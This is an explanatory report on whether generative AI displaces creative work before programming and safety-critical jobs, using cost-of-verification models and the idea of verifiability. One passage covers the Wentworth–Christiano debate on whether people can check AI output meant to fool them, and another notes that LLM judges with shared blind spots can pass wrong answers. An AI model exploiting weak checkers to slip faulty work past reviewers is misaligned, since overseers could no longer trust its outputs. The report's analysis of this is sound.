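# Which occupations generative AI displaces first: creative work, safety-critical work and the role of correctness

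## What is the claim, and what did people expect before it?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code from a request in ordinary language. Since 2022, economists, investors and the workers concerned have argued about whose paid work it will take over first. One well-known answer came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) argued in *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers, because a picture, unlike a program, mostly doesn't have to be correct.

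In its wider form, the claim is that generative AI displaces artistic rendering early but takes longer to displace safety-critical tasks and software transformation. Artistic rendering means making finished pictures, text or music to order. Safety-critical tasks are those in which an error can kill or injure people, and the usual examples are flying an airliner and driving a truck. Software transformation means changing existing code without changing what it does, for instance by translating it into another programming language. The a16z post itself compares only image generation with code generation. It does not mention pilots, so anyone who extends the claim to them is relying on the reasoning about errors rather than on evidence from the post.

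In this report, displacement means a fall in paid human work in an occupation because AI does some of it. It can take the form of fewer jobs, fewer commissions, less hiring or lower pay. The broad definition matters for freelance illustrators, who have no post for an employer to cut. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them, so an occupation can have high exposure and no displacement. A correctness standard is an agreed test of whether output is acceptable. Payroll software has one, because it must pay people the right amount, but there is hardly any such standard for a book cover.

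### How to tell displacement from a bad year

If illustrators' earnings drop in the year after an image generator comes out, AI may be the cause, but so may a slump in advertising. Economists often address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected group.

Take an invented example. Illustrators on a freelance site average 20 commissions a month before the generator appears and 14 after it. Wedding photographers on the same site, whose work requires them to turn up in person, go from 20 to 18. The estimated effect of the generator is the first change minus the second:

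(14 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −4 commissions a month.

The photographers' loss of two is an estimate of what would have happened to the illustrators anyway. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) gives the classic real example, a study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, in February and again in November. They used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the rise.

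The central assumption behind that substitution is parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the average outcomes of the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the groups may start at different levels, so long as the gap between them would have stayed the same. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two further conditions, that nobody changes behaviour before the event and that the event does not affect the comparison group. Studies of AI can easily violate the last condition. If photographers are the comparison group, for example, an illustrator who loses commissions may start photographing weddings, which leaves less work for each photographer and makes the estimated effect too small.

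### Creative work was supposed to come last

Ten years before the a16z post, the usual forecast was the reverse. In *DALL•E 2*, an April 2022 blog post about the image generator his company OpenAI had just announced, Sam Altman recalled the conventional wisdom of a decade earlier that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and perhaps someday creative work. He now expected the opposite order. He had once shared the old view. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that he told a conference in 2014 that no computer system was anywhere near good at cases requiring "judgment or creativity or empathy".

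The most detailed version of the old forecast came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. They held that, given enough data, machines could already do almost any task that avoided three engineering "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room; social intelligence; and creative intelligence, the one that concerns artists. Their account of creative intelligence was more careful than the forecast's later reputation suggests. They thought the hard part was making something valuable rather than something new, since a drawing program called AARON had already produced thousands of line drawings. Someone would have to state what makes a picture good clearly enough to program it, and people disagree about that across cultures and over time.

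To turn this into numbers, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand: 1 if they thought machines could do every task in it, 0 if not. A statistical classifier then learned how those labels went with nine ratings from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Two of the nine, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, stood for creative intelligence. From the ratings the classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of "computerisation". These are the entries in the original table that bear on the a16z claim:

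| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 0.042 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Software developers, systems software | 0.13 |
| Airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers | 0.18 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Commercial pilots | 0.55 |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 0.79 |
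| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 |

Frey and Osborne classed occupations scoring above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk, and they read the scale as a rough timeline. Transport, office and factory jobs would be automated in a first wave, and creative occupations in a second, after a plateau of unknown length. This order puts drivers early and illustrators late, which is close to the reverse of the later claim.

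The table puts computer programmers in the middle, at 0.48, but gives application developers the same score as fine artists. The text went further and suggested that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", with algorithms that learn to write programs from a human's specification. Airline pilots' jobs are rated fairly safe from automation, but the danger of errors played no part in that score, because none of the nine ratings measured how much harm a mistake would do.

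These figures are estimates of whether technology could take over a whole occupation within some unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They measure neither displacement nor exposure as defined above, and Frey and Osborne said they made no attempt to predict how many jobs would go. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. The classifier could learn from half of the hand labels and reproduce most of the other half, which shows that the researchers labelled consistently, not that their forecast was right. If they were wrong about originality, the classifier repeated that error across all 702 occupations.

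Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) explicitly linked creativity to a low risk of automation in *Creativity vs. Robots*, a report for the British innovation charity Nesta. They scored occupations for creativity and compared those scores with the occupations' computerisation probabilities. In highly creative occupations, 86 percent of workers in the United States and 87 percent in Britain faced low or no risk, and none in either country faced high risk. Frey and Osborne summarised the finding on a slide in their talk *Technology at Work*: "We find creative jobs to be non-automatable." The result was partly built in, because the creativity scores and the computerisation probabilities drew on the same O\*NET ratings.

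The reason that Bakhshi and colleagues gave is more interesting than the percentages. Computers do best, they wrote, when performance "can be straightforwardly quantified and therefore evaluated", and badly when nobody can specify the final product in advance. So they noticed the same feature of creative work that the a16z authors would notice in 2022, the lack of a correctness standard, and drew the opposite conclusion from it. Without a standard there was nothing to program towards. (A later argument, that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, revives much of this reasoning.)

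In between, developers changed how they built AI systems. They no longer had to define a good picture and write rules for making one, because a model could learn from a vast collection of existing pictures and users could pick the outputs they liked. Ten years after their forecast, Frey and Osborne recalled in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* having written that a computer could make a subtle joke if it had a large enough store of human jokes and a way to benchmark the results. "We now have both," they added. They still thought AI was better at sequels than at new kinds of art, but they no longer treated creative work as a whole as safe from automation.

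### The a16z argument of 2022

Appenzeller and colleagues based their argument on two products available at the time. GitHub Copilot suggests code to programmers while they type. Stable Diffusion turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture.

A program that is nearly right can still fail or let an attacker in, so someone who understands programming has to verify it. The authors put that effort at "nearly the same level as creating it to begin with", which would mean that generating the code saves little. Asking for more code at once doesn't help, because there is then more to check. They cited a study that tested scenarios matching known high-risk weaknesses and found vulnerabilities in 40 percent of the generated code. They also cited estimates that Copilot made developers at most about twice as productive. Programming had already survived as an occupation when programmers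 moved from assembly language, which spells out the processor's individual instructions, to the more readable language C, a change that by some estimates made them two to five times as productive.

Most of this checking is unnecessary for a picture. The user types a prompt and picks from a dozen suggestions in under a minute. Guido Appenzeller retrained an image model on a few dozen photographs of himself for about $0.50 of computing. Each new portrait, such as one of him as Captain America or in Paris, then took a few seconds and cost about $0.001. For comparison, the authors imagined an artist who delivers a custom image in one hour for $10. They noted that this is implausibly cheap, since real commissions take days or weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Even at $10, the artist's image costs 10,000 times as much as the model's, which is the authors' "four orders of magnitude".

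That ratio leaves out the time of the person who picks the picture. At the same $10 an hour, a minute of that time costs about 17 cents, far more than the computing, and cuts the advantage from 10,000-fold to roughly 60-fold. That is still more than enough for the argument, but nearly all the remaining cost, even for pictures, is human judgement. A client who needs forty rounds to get a product shot exactly right will save far less than claimed.

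The authors' second argument was about recombination rather than checking. They thought new combinations of old work may be enough for most of what people want from art, as the film and music industries have always sold imitations of past hits. They thought complex software was harder to recombine because much of its value lies in a "long tail" of details: workarounds, trade-offs and knowledge that only the people who run the system have. This argument bears more directly on software transformation than the point about Copilot does, since anyone who rewrites an old system has to preserve those details.

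From this they forecast that AI would disrupt creative work of every sort, visual, textual or musical, "long before systems building". They hedged the forecast by writing that the field's pace made confident prediction hard, limiting the point about Copilot to "its current form", and expecting artists to adopt the models as tools. Their wording also shifted from replacing artists, in a heading, to disrupting creative endeavours, in the conclusion, and disruption could mean anything from new software to a lost livelihood. The forecast gives an order but no dates. The fairest test is probably whether artists' paid work fell earlier than programmers' did, and whether the need for correctness explains the gap.

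Altman had made a similar comparison seven months earlier. He wrote that Copilot was still very far from creating a full program, whereas DALL•E 2 could produce a "complete work". He was describing what the two products could do that spring, and that difference might not last.

### The 2023 version, and what it gave away

Martin Casado, who co-wrote the 2022 post, returned to correctness the following August with a colleague. *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* (Casado and Wang, 2023) tries to explain why AI had made so much money for large companies and so little for start-ups. Much of the answer is the long tail, the many rare situations that together make up a large part of what a system must handle. Because of it, each further step towards reliability costs more than the one before. In their hypothetical example, a robot that picks cherries might cost $20 million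 to develop at 80 percent accuracy, $200 million at 90 percent and $1 billion at 95 percent.

Casado and Wang's main example of a task where correctness is expensive was self-driving cars, which must handle an endless range of unusual situations without serious mistakes. Companies had invested an estimated $75 billion in the technology, but many of the vehicles still relied on human oversight, and the economics did not yet match those of an ordinary ride-hailing driver. Casado and Wang expected the economics to surpass those of human drivers "soon", and thought trucking and fixed routes were more promising than general driving.

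In their view, generative AI avoided the problem because most of its uses had no formal notion of correctness. A story or a virtual companion is correct if it appeals to the user. They conceded that code is different, but said that writing software with AI works because it goes step by step, and the user reads each answer and steers the next one. In a talk that September, *The Economic Case for Generative AI (presentation)*, Casado (2023) explained the business logic. Start-ups used to pay a "human in the loop" to catch the machine's mistakes, but now the customer did that work.

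In 2022 the need to check AI's output was the reason it would not replace programmers, but by 2023 the user's checking had become the reason coding was a good market. Casado and Wang listed programmers with lawyers and therapists as highly paid workers whose tasks generative AI could perform at a fraction of the cost, but did not say it would replace all such work. Moving the checking from the company to the customer improves the start-up's profit margin, which investors ask about, but does not make the checking cheaper. Whether fewer programmers get paid depends on the total amount of checking left to do, and on that question AI's later record with large rewrites has gone well beyond the expectations in either text.

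Frey and Osborne, writing from outside the industry, reached a similar view of driving. They wrote that people can edit or delete a fake image but nobody can reverse a fatal crash, so they expected companies to use AI in low-stakes settings first. Their argument is about the harm an error does, while the Copilot argument was about the labour of finding errors, so the two may lead to different predictions for some jobs.

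Casado and Wang are investors at a16z, which makes money when AI companies grow. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm about the size of the market, but it gives them no obvious motive to pick artists over programmers as the first to be displaced. They also expected cheaper creation to increase demand and eventually create more jobs, not cause mass unemployment. They appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises.

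On the 60-fold figure above, clients would have to order sixty times as many pictures to keep total spending level, and even then, little of the money might go to artists. Frey and Osborne doubted that demand would grow that much, because people do not gain more hours to watch, read and listen when content gets cheaper. They expected newcomers with AI tools to enter creative work and push down the pay of those already there. They compared this to what happened to taxi drivers. Frey and a colleague had found that when Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but the number of jobs did not fall.

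## How does the need to be correct decide whether a task is automated?

Appenzeller and colleagues wrote that a picture mostly doesn't have to be correct, which could mean any of four things. There may be no standard of correctness, so nobody can prove the picture wrong. Checking it may take little effort, because a glance is enough. Using a bad picture may do little harm. And the user may be able to throw a bad picture away and ask for another before anyone relies on it. All four are true of a stock illustration, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other jobs one can be true without the others.

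| Task | Is there an agreed standard? | What does checking take? | What harm does a missed error do? | Can the user discard a bad output in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock illustration | Loose: the client has to like it | Seconds, by eye | Little: a dull or odd picture | Yes |
| Legal brief | Firm for citations, loose for persuasion | Hours of a lawyer's reading | A lost case or a penalty from the court | Yes, until filing |
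| Code change | Firm where tests or a specification exist | Seconds with good tests, an hour or more by reading | Anything from nothing to a break-in | Yes, until release and often after |
| Flight | Firm: everyone arrives unhurt | A qualified person watching throughout | Possibly hundreds of deaths | Rarely |

The flight has the clearest standard of the four, since passengers, airlines and regulators all agree on what a good flight is. Flying is hard to automate because of the factors in the other columns. A pilot can sometimes discard a bad output by breaking off a landing and trying again, but only while height and fuel remain. Most of the checking therefore has to be done on the aircraft's systems rather than on each flight, which means proving very low failure rates before anyone boards.

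How hard it is to verify code depends on what the user wants to know. The economist Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, along with whether an image looks good. He lists whether code fulfils its specification as hard to verify. Tests can miss cases that the specification covers. For example, a payroll program can pass all its tests and still underpay staff who change departments in the middle of a month. The a16z claim concerns whether code fulfils its specification.

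A lawyer can discard a bad brief at any time before filing it, but finding out that it is bad takes work. Every case it cites must exist and support the point, and the lawyer answers to the court for both. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, calls the result *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025). In the university's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he hypothesizes that lawyers spend the time AI saves them on checking its work, which often leaves the tools with negligible value. A practitioner replying on the Canadian legal site Slaw, in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that no fresh evidence supports the hypothesis and that lawyers look for gains on parts of a file, not all of it. The objection seems fair, since a lawyer might let AI draft a chronology, which she can compare with the documents in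 front of her, and still do the legal research herself.

### A simple cost model

Low checking costs and the chance to try again can make up for a generator's frequent errors. We can use a simple model to work out how much. Suppose an output costs g to generate and v to check, and is good with probability p. The check catches a bad output with probability d, in which case the user discards it and tries again. A bad output that the check misses does harm worth H. For simplicity, assume the check never rejects a good output.

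The user accepts every good output and every bad one that the check misses, so the share accepted is

A = p + (1 − p)(1 − d).

Getting one accepted output takes 1/A tries on average, and each try costs g + v. Of the outputs that the user accepts, a share (1 − p)(1 − d)/A are bad, and each of those costs H. Together this makes

cost per accepted output = (g + v)/A + H(1 − p)(1 − d)/A.

AI saves money when this comes to less than the cost of paying a person, including the cost of the person's own mistakes.

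Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, and compare the result with a human expert's fee. This is the formula above with free and perfect checking (v = 0 and d = 1), which leaves only g/p. They could leave out checking because their test questions had known answers. They found that the cost of a correct answer on complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. In paid work, somebody has to find out whether the answer is right, so the other terms can matter far more.

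The following numbers are invented. If the checker earns $60 an hour, 15 seconds spent checking a picture costs $0.25 and an hour spent reading code costs $60.

| Case | g | v | p | d | H | AI, per accepted output | Human, errors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, judged by eye | $0.01 | $0.25 | 0.1 | 0.95 | $1 | $2.10 | $100 |
| Code, read by a programmer | $0.01 | $60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $1,000 | $267 | $150 |
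| Same code, good test suite | $0.01 | $1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | $1,000 | $12 | $150 |

Nine in ten of the image generator's pictures here are unusable. The client looks at about seven before accepting one, and nearly a third of the accepted pictures are bad. These failures matter little because looking costs 25 cents and a bad picture costs a dollar. The code generator is right five times as often but still costs more than the programmer. Generating and reading code costs $100 per accepted change, and missed errors add another $167 because one accepted change in six is faulty. The labour of checking, which a16z stressed, therefore costs less than the missed errors.

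With the same generator and the same harm from errors, replacing the human reader with a test suite, an automatic checker, cuts the cost to $12. The full saving requires the tests to be both cheap and reliable. If they were as cheap but missed as many errors as the human reader, the cost would be $168, still more than the programmer costs. If a human reader caught 99 percent of errors but still took an hour, the cost would be $129, a modest saving.

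AI now saves more on code, at $138 per change, than on pictures, at about $98 each. Suppose a fussier art director needs one exact product shot, spends five minutes on each candidate, finds one in a hundred acceptable and rejects 99 percent of the unacceptable ones. The AI picture then costs about $252, compared with $100 for the artist's. On these numbers, AI replaces the programmer before the artist, even though the program has to be correct and the picture still has no formal standard to meet.

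The $12 leaves out the cost of writing the tests. If the suite costs $10,000, the firm needs about 73 accepted changes to break even, so large or long-lived programs benefit first. A better generator would also lower the cost. With p at 0.9, each accepted change costs about $87 when a person reads the code and there is no test suite. Making generation cheaper would save almost nothing, since g is only one cent of each try. Better generation and automatic checking may not be independent, because developers can use an automatic checker to train the generator as well as to filter its output.

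The formula fits flights badly, because a flight can almost never be discarded. If d is zero, every output counts as accepted, so more tries don't help and the formula reduces to g + v + H(1 − p). Suppose a crash costs $1 billion and the pilots cost $1,000 per flight. Replacing them with a machine that needs no supervision then saves money only if it adds less than one crash per million flights.

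Making more attempts helps only up to a point, even when the user can discard bad outputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies models that keep writing new programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, more attempts cannot make that error less likely. On two standard sets of programming exercises with incomplete tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from wrong programs that passed outweighed the gain from additional correct ones.

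### Who checks, and who pays for a missed error?

Small differences in a checker's skill can decide whether a firm uses AI at all. When a programmer checks the code by reading it, the cost is $154 if they catch 96 percent of errors and $146 if they catch 97 percent. The first programmer should write the code by hand, and the second should delegate it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that such jumps are a general feature of delegating work that someone must check. In its model, workers also choose how thoroughly to check, and spotting errors takes more effort the more thorough the check is. The best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, so a slight change in skill can move a worker from one to the other.

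They also assume that a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand instead of asking the AI again. With the invented numbers for the test suite, doing so would raise the cost from $12 to about $80 per change. Most of the saving therefore comes from repeatedly discarding work without involving a person.

Huang and colleagues separate the worker's interests from the employer's. A worker who bears little of the loss from a mistake may rationally give the task to AI and not check the result, even when this leaves the employer worse off. The same conflict can arise between a firm and the public. If the firm in the example bears only $100 of the $1,000 that a faulty change costs, AI code that a human reads costs it $117, and it will probably switch if nearly all of the programmer's $150 is pay. The customers still need correct software, but their need protects the programmer's job only if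 somebody makes the firm pay for errors.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They argue that a firm can safely automate a task when the machine costs less than the worker and checking costs less than the firm's budget for it. Legal liability raises that budget. Where liability is weak, firms have a reason to deploy AI without checking it. The delay before an error comes to light also matters. It is milliseconds for a compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, but years for an investment. In their model, the cost of checking equals the expert's wage times this delay, divided by the expert's experience. The formula is an assumption rather than a measurement, and it probably overstates the cost of checking some slow tasks, but it explains why even a brief review of a long-term plan can be an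 expensive commitment for the person who signs it off.

Their account of the first AI products differs from the a16z one. They observe that early users mostly turned to AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. On this view, code and images both suited early AI products, and the hard cases are long, consequential tasks of any kind.

The number of qualified checkers also matters. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates producing a first version from judging whether it is correct and fit for use. In its worked example, a mechanical check covers 20 percent of the checking and the available people can handle half of the rest, so 60 percent of outputs get checked. If AI doubles the number of outputs, the share checked falls to 40 percent with the same reviewers. Where the check is entirely mechanical, the share stays at 100 percent. A firm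 that expands output with AI can therefore produce more than its reviewers can check, and may have to hire more of them.

Gan scored all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET by how much they involve producing rather than judging. White-collar occupations with more producing have grown more slowly, as the theory would suggest, but this has been true in every period since 2012, and the pattern did not change after 2022. Something other than generative AI must therefore explain the slower growth in at least the earlier years.

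### The 2017 criteria

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017), published five years before the a16z post, treats two of the four properties as separate criteria. It lists eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning, which trains software on examples instead of programming its rules. One is clear feedback, with goals and measures that people can define. Another is tolerance for error, with no need for provably correct or optimal solutions. The other six are well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, no long chains of reasoning, no need to explain a decision in detail, a task that doesn't change quickly, and no need for physical dexterity.

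A task can meet only one of the two criteria. Steering a car gives clear feedback but tolerates few errors, while illustration tolerates errors but gives no clear feedback. Feedback matters for learning, because a system trains best against a definite measure of success. Error tolerance matters for use, because systems that learn from statistics rarely reach 100 percent accuracy. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe error tolerance as a constraint on adoption.

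They expected AI to take over creative tasks only where software could automatically rate each solution as right or wrong, or at least better or worse. This reasoning conflicts with the later a16z argument. Their example was a heat exchanger created by design software, which met the requirements for weight, strength and cooling better than any human design and looked nothing like what an engineer would draw.

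Image generators later worked without such a standard. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had limited their criteria to the methods dominant at the time, and some are now out of date. Long chains of reasoning, for example, no longer rule a task out. The criterion of error tolerance has held up better, probably because it describes the job rather than the technology.

### Is checking really easier than doing?

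The argument so far assumes that checking an output takes much less work than producing it, which isn't true of some tasks. Mochen Yang's *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation: to be certain that a translated paragraph is right, a person more or less has to translate it. Pulling one figure out of a badly formatted PDF is similar, because the checker has to open the file and find the figure again. In the model, the cost of checking, v, is then about as large as the cost of doing the work by hand. Since each accepted output takes at least one try, AI cannot save anything for a user who insists on a full check, though it can still save money for other users.

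The more general objection, which John Wentworth raised in a debate among AI safety researchers, is that checking is not always easier than producing. Many people find it obvious that checking is easier, since a password is easier to check than to guess. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth replied that such examples come from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check, so they are little evidence about other problems. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

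Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, thought the halting problem example had little bearing on handing work to AI. He answered that it is easier to review a paper than to write one, and easier to see that a piece of software is useful than to build it. He compared the halting problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and some philosophy, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. The customer can also send back a program that nobody can understand.

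Wentworth answered that this works only when nobody is trying to fool the customer. He argued that reviewing papers is easy because reviewers don't have to catch every flaw, and that verifying that software is secure is harder than writing secure software. Christiano conceded the point about arbitrary software, but argued that AI systems could point out particular security holes, which others can usually confirm quickly. One commenter noted that confirming flaws one at a time doesn't show that none are left.

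The commenter is right, but H affects how much that matters. Wentworth and Christiano were discussing whether people could safely delegate AI safety research, where a single missed flaw might be catastrophic. For most commercial work, including stock illustration and many code changes, a good chance of catching a bad output is enough. It isn't enough for a flight, which the customer also can't send back.

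Wentworth widened his claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it was bad in ways he had never noticed, such as a desk and screen that slowly give him a sore neck. Commenters replied that this shows checking is hard, not that it is harder than making a desk. But he bought the desk anyway, which matters more for displacement. Buyers who can't see a flaw don't insist on something better, so difficulty in checking can speed up displacement if clients accept machine work whose faults they can't detect.

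Sometimes the producer can make the checker's job easier. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), the consultant John D. Cook describes optimisation problems whose solutions come with a certificate, a short proof that no better solution exists. Finding the solution may require a large computer, while a phone could check the certificate. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable where checking is far easier than solving. Cunningham recommends applying this to ordinary work by asking the AI for both an answer and a way to verify it, as programmers do when they ask for a program and its tests. For a legal memo, the AI could supply a list of things to check, including whether each citation is accurate. This lowers v, though the AI's list can omit what the AI got wrong.

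Using a second AI as the checker also lowers v, but it may lower d as well. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the producer creates false confidence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that when language models used as judges share blind spots, adding more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to get through. It also finds that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. This needn't cancel the benefit of a stronger generator. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while d falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong still falls, from about 1 percent to 0.6 percent.

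AI checkers look more promising on questions of fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to open language models from four families and found that the models could reliably recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but also kept confirming the old one. A checker with this fault could approve a legal brief that relies on a rule the courts have since overturned.

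## Why might a clear standard of correctness speed automation up?

Appenzeller and colleagues considered the checking that a model's output needs, which is greater for a program than for a picture. But a standard of correctness also matters earlier, during training. If software can tell good output from bad, a model can practise on a huge number of problems without a person checking each answer, and it may improve until the errors that worried Appenzeller and colleagues are rare. On this reasoning, AI should improve fastest at work that has to be correct, which would put programmers at risk sooner than the 2022 claim implies.

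### Practice with an automatic checker

Researchers call this kind of practice reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The model receives a problem and writes 16 answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A checker gives each answer a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next problem. For code, the checker can be a test suite that gives 1 to a program that passes and 0 to one that fails.

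Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, weight each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. If 4 of 16 programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The model finds a correct program by trial, so no person has to supply one, and training makes the model more likely to write such programs again.

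If all 16 programs fail, these differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail all 16 about 85 percent of the time. Practice therefore works best on problems the model already solves sometimes, which is one reason developers start with a model that has learned from human examples.

The method also needs a very large number of checks. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical questions, so one pass, with 16 answers to each question, produces 320,000 answers. At the earlier cost model's rate of $60 an hour, paying a person to spend an hour checking each answer would cost about $19 million. Even 15 seconds per answer would take 1,333 hours and cost $80,000. A client can check one picture almost for free, but a developer who uses this method to train a model to make pictures needs software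 to check them.

### Why imitation was enough for pictures

Image generators first learned by imitation. Stable Diffusion learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web. Software added random noise to a picture, and the model learned to estimate that noise from the altered picture and its caption. The correct answer was always available because the software had added the noise itself. A trained model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. This training has an automatic score, but it measures how well the model recovers existing pictures.

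The model behind GitHub Copilot had learned by imitating existing code, much as image generators had learned from existing pictures. Imitation often produces a good enough picture, but a program that resembles correct programs may not run. The a16z post compared image and code models that had both learned by imitation, and its forecast did not account for how code models might improve through practice against tests.

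Training a model to imitate experts can also work less well than having it practise against a clear standard. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model to imitate experts' answers to health questions, it scored 20.4 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The model scored 35.9 percent when it instead practised answering and was graded against checklists. The comparison somewhat favours practice, since HealthBench uses checklists too.

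### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned the general idea into a prediction that July. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks "easy to verify" into five properties. Pictures made to order and code translation, the artistic and software tasks in the claim, compare as follows:

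| Wei's property | Picture made to order | Translating a program into another language |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees which solutions are good | No, apart from plain mistakes such as a missing person | Yes: the new program must do what the old one does |
| A check takes a few seconds | Yes, by eye | Often, once tests exist |
| It is possible to check many solutions at once | Only if software does the judging | Yes, on as many computers as the developer will pay for |
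| The check closely tracks real quality | Loosely, because tastes differ | Closely for the cases tested, poorly for rare cases and security |
| It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse | Roughly, by asking which of two people prefer | Yes, by the share of tests passed |

The picture fully meets one of Wei's five criteria, and the translation meets most of them because the old program works as an answer key. A developer can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, which isn't possible when writing a program from scratch. a16z was right that old systems contain a long tail of workarounds, and the comparison will reveal a lost workaround only if a test input triggers it. Even so, the wider claim is that software transformation will come late, while by Wei's criteria it is one of the easiest kinds of programming to train for.

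Wei's example of easy checking is less convincing. He writes that engineers take years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether strangers can read private messages. Wei accepts that some code, such as certain data-processing programs, takes as long to check as to write, which is roughly what a16z said about code in general.

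He adds that people can change this by doing some work in advance, such as writing thorough tests. To some extent, then, an employer can pay to make work easier to verify. As in the cost model, the expense pays off only over many uses, so a bank with thousands of similar programs to convert can justify it more easily than a publisher that commissions forty different book covers a year.

Wei supports the law by noting that most of the benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly measure progress where checking is easy, they will mostly find it there, whatever happens elsewhere. Still, the gains have been strikingly fast. Seb Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that accuracy on SWE-bench,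 which tests AI's fixes for real software faults, rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent in a year. The "law" is better read as a rule of thumb, because Wei calls the ease of training "proportional" to verifiability without giving a scale for either.

### Karpathy's prediction about creative work

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, made a similar argument that November and applied it to jobs. In *Verifiability* (2025), he writes that the best predictor of whether computers would affect a job in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. Developers now set a goal and let training find the program, so he thinks the best predictor today is whether software can verify the work.

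Karpathy thinks the speed of automation depends on whether an AI can practise the task. It must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. If any of these is missing, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skill carries over from other tasks. Flying an airliner has a very clear standard of success, but an AI can't learn by repeatedly crashing real aircraft, so its practice depends on how closely a simulator matches real flight.

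Karpathy expects AI to advance quickly in mathematics and code, possibly beyond the best human experts, but expects creative and strategic work to lag. This contradicts the a16z forecast.

Part of the conflict comes from treating AI's ability and the displacement it causes as the same thing. Karpathy is predicting how fast AI improves, whereas an illustrator loses a commission as soon as an AI picture is good enough for the client. Imitating human work may have made AI's pictures good enough in 2022, but not yet its code. If so, both forecasts would be partly right, with cheap, anonymous creative work losing customers first and programming following later but faster.

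Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks also includes a measure that applies to creative work, "amount of time spent watching videos". People disagree about whether a video is good, but a platform can measure how long they watch it, and an advertiser can count clicks. Commercial creative work may therefore have a usable reward for training a model, even though art has no correctness standard. Training on audience reactions is slower than training against a test suite because real people have to watch each attempt. It would also teach the model what holds attention, which the artist and the client may not want.

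### What the economists add

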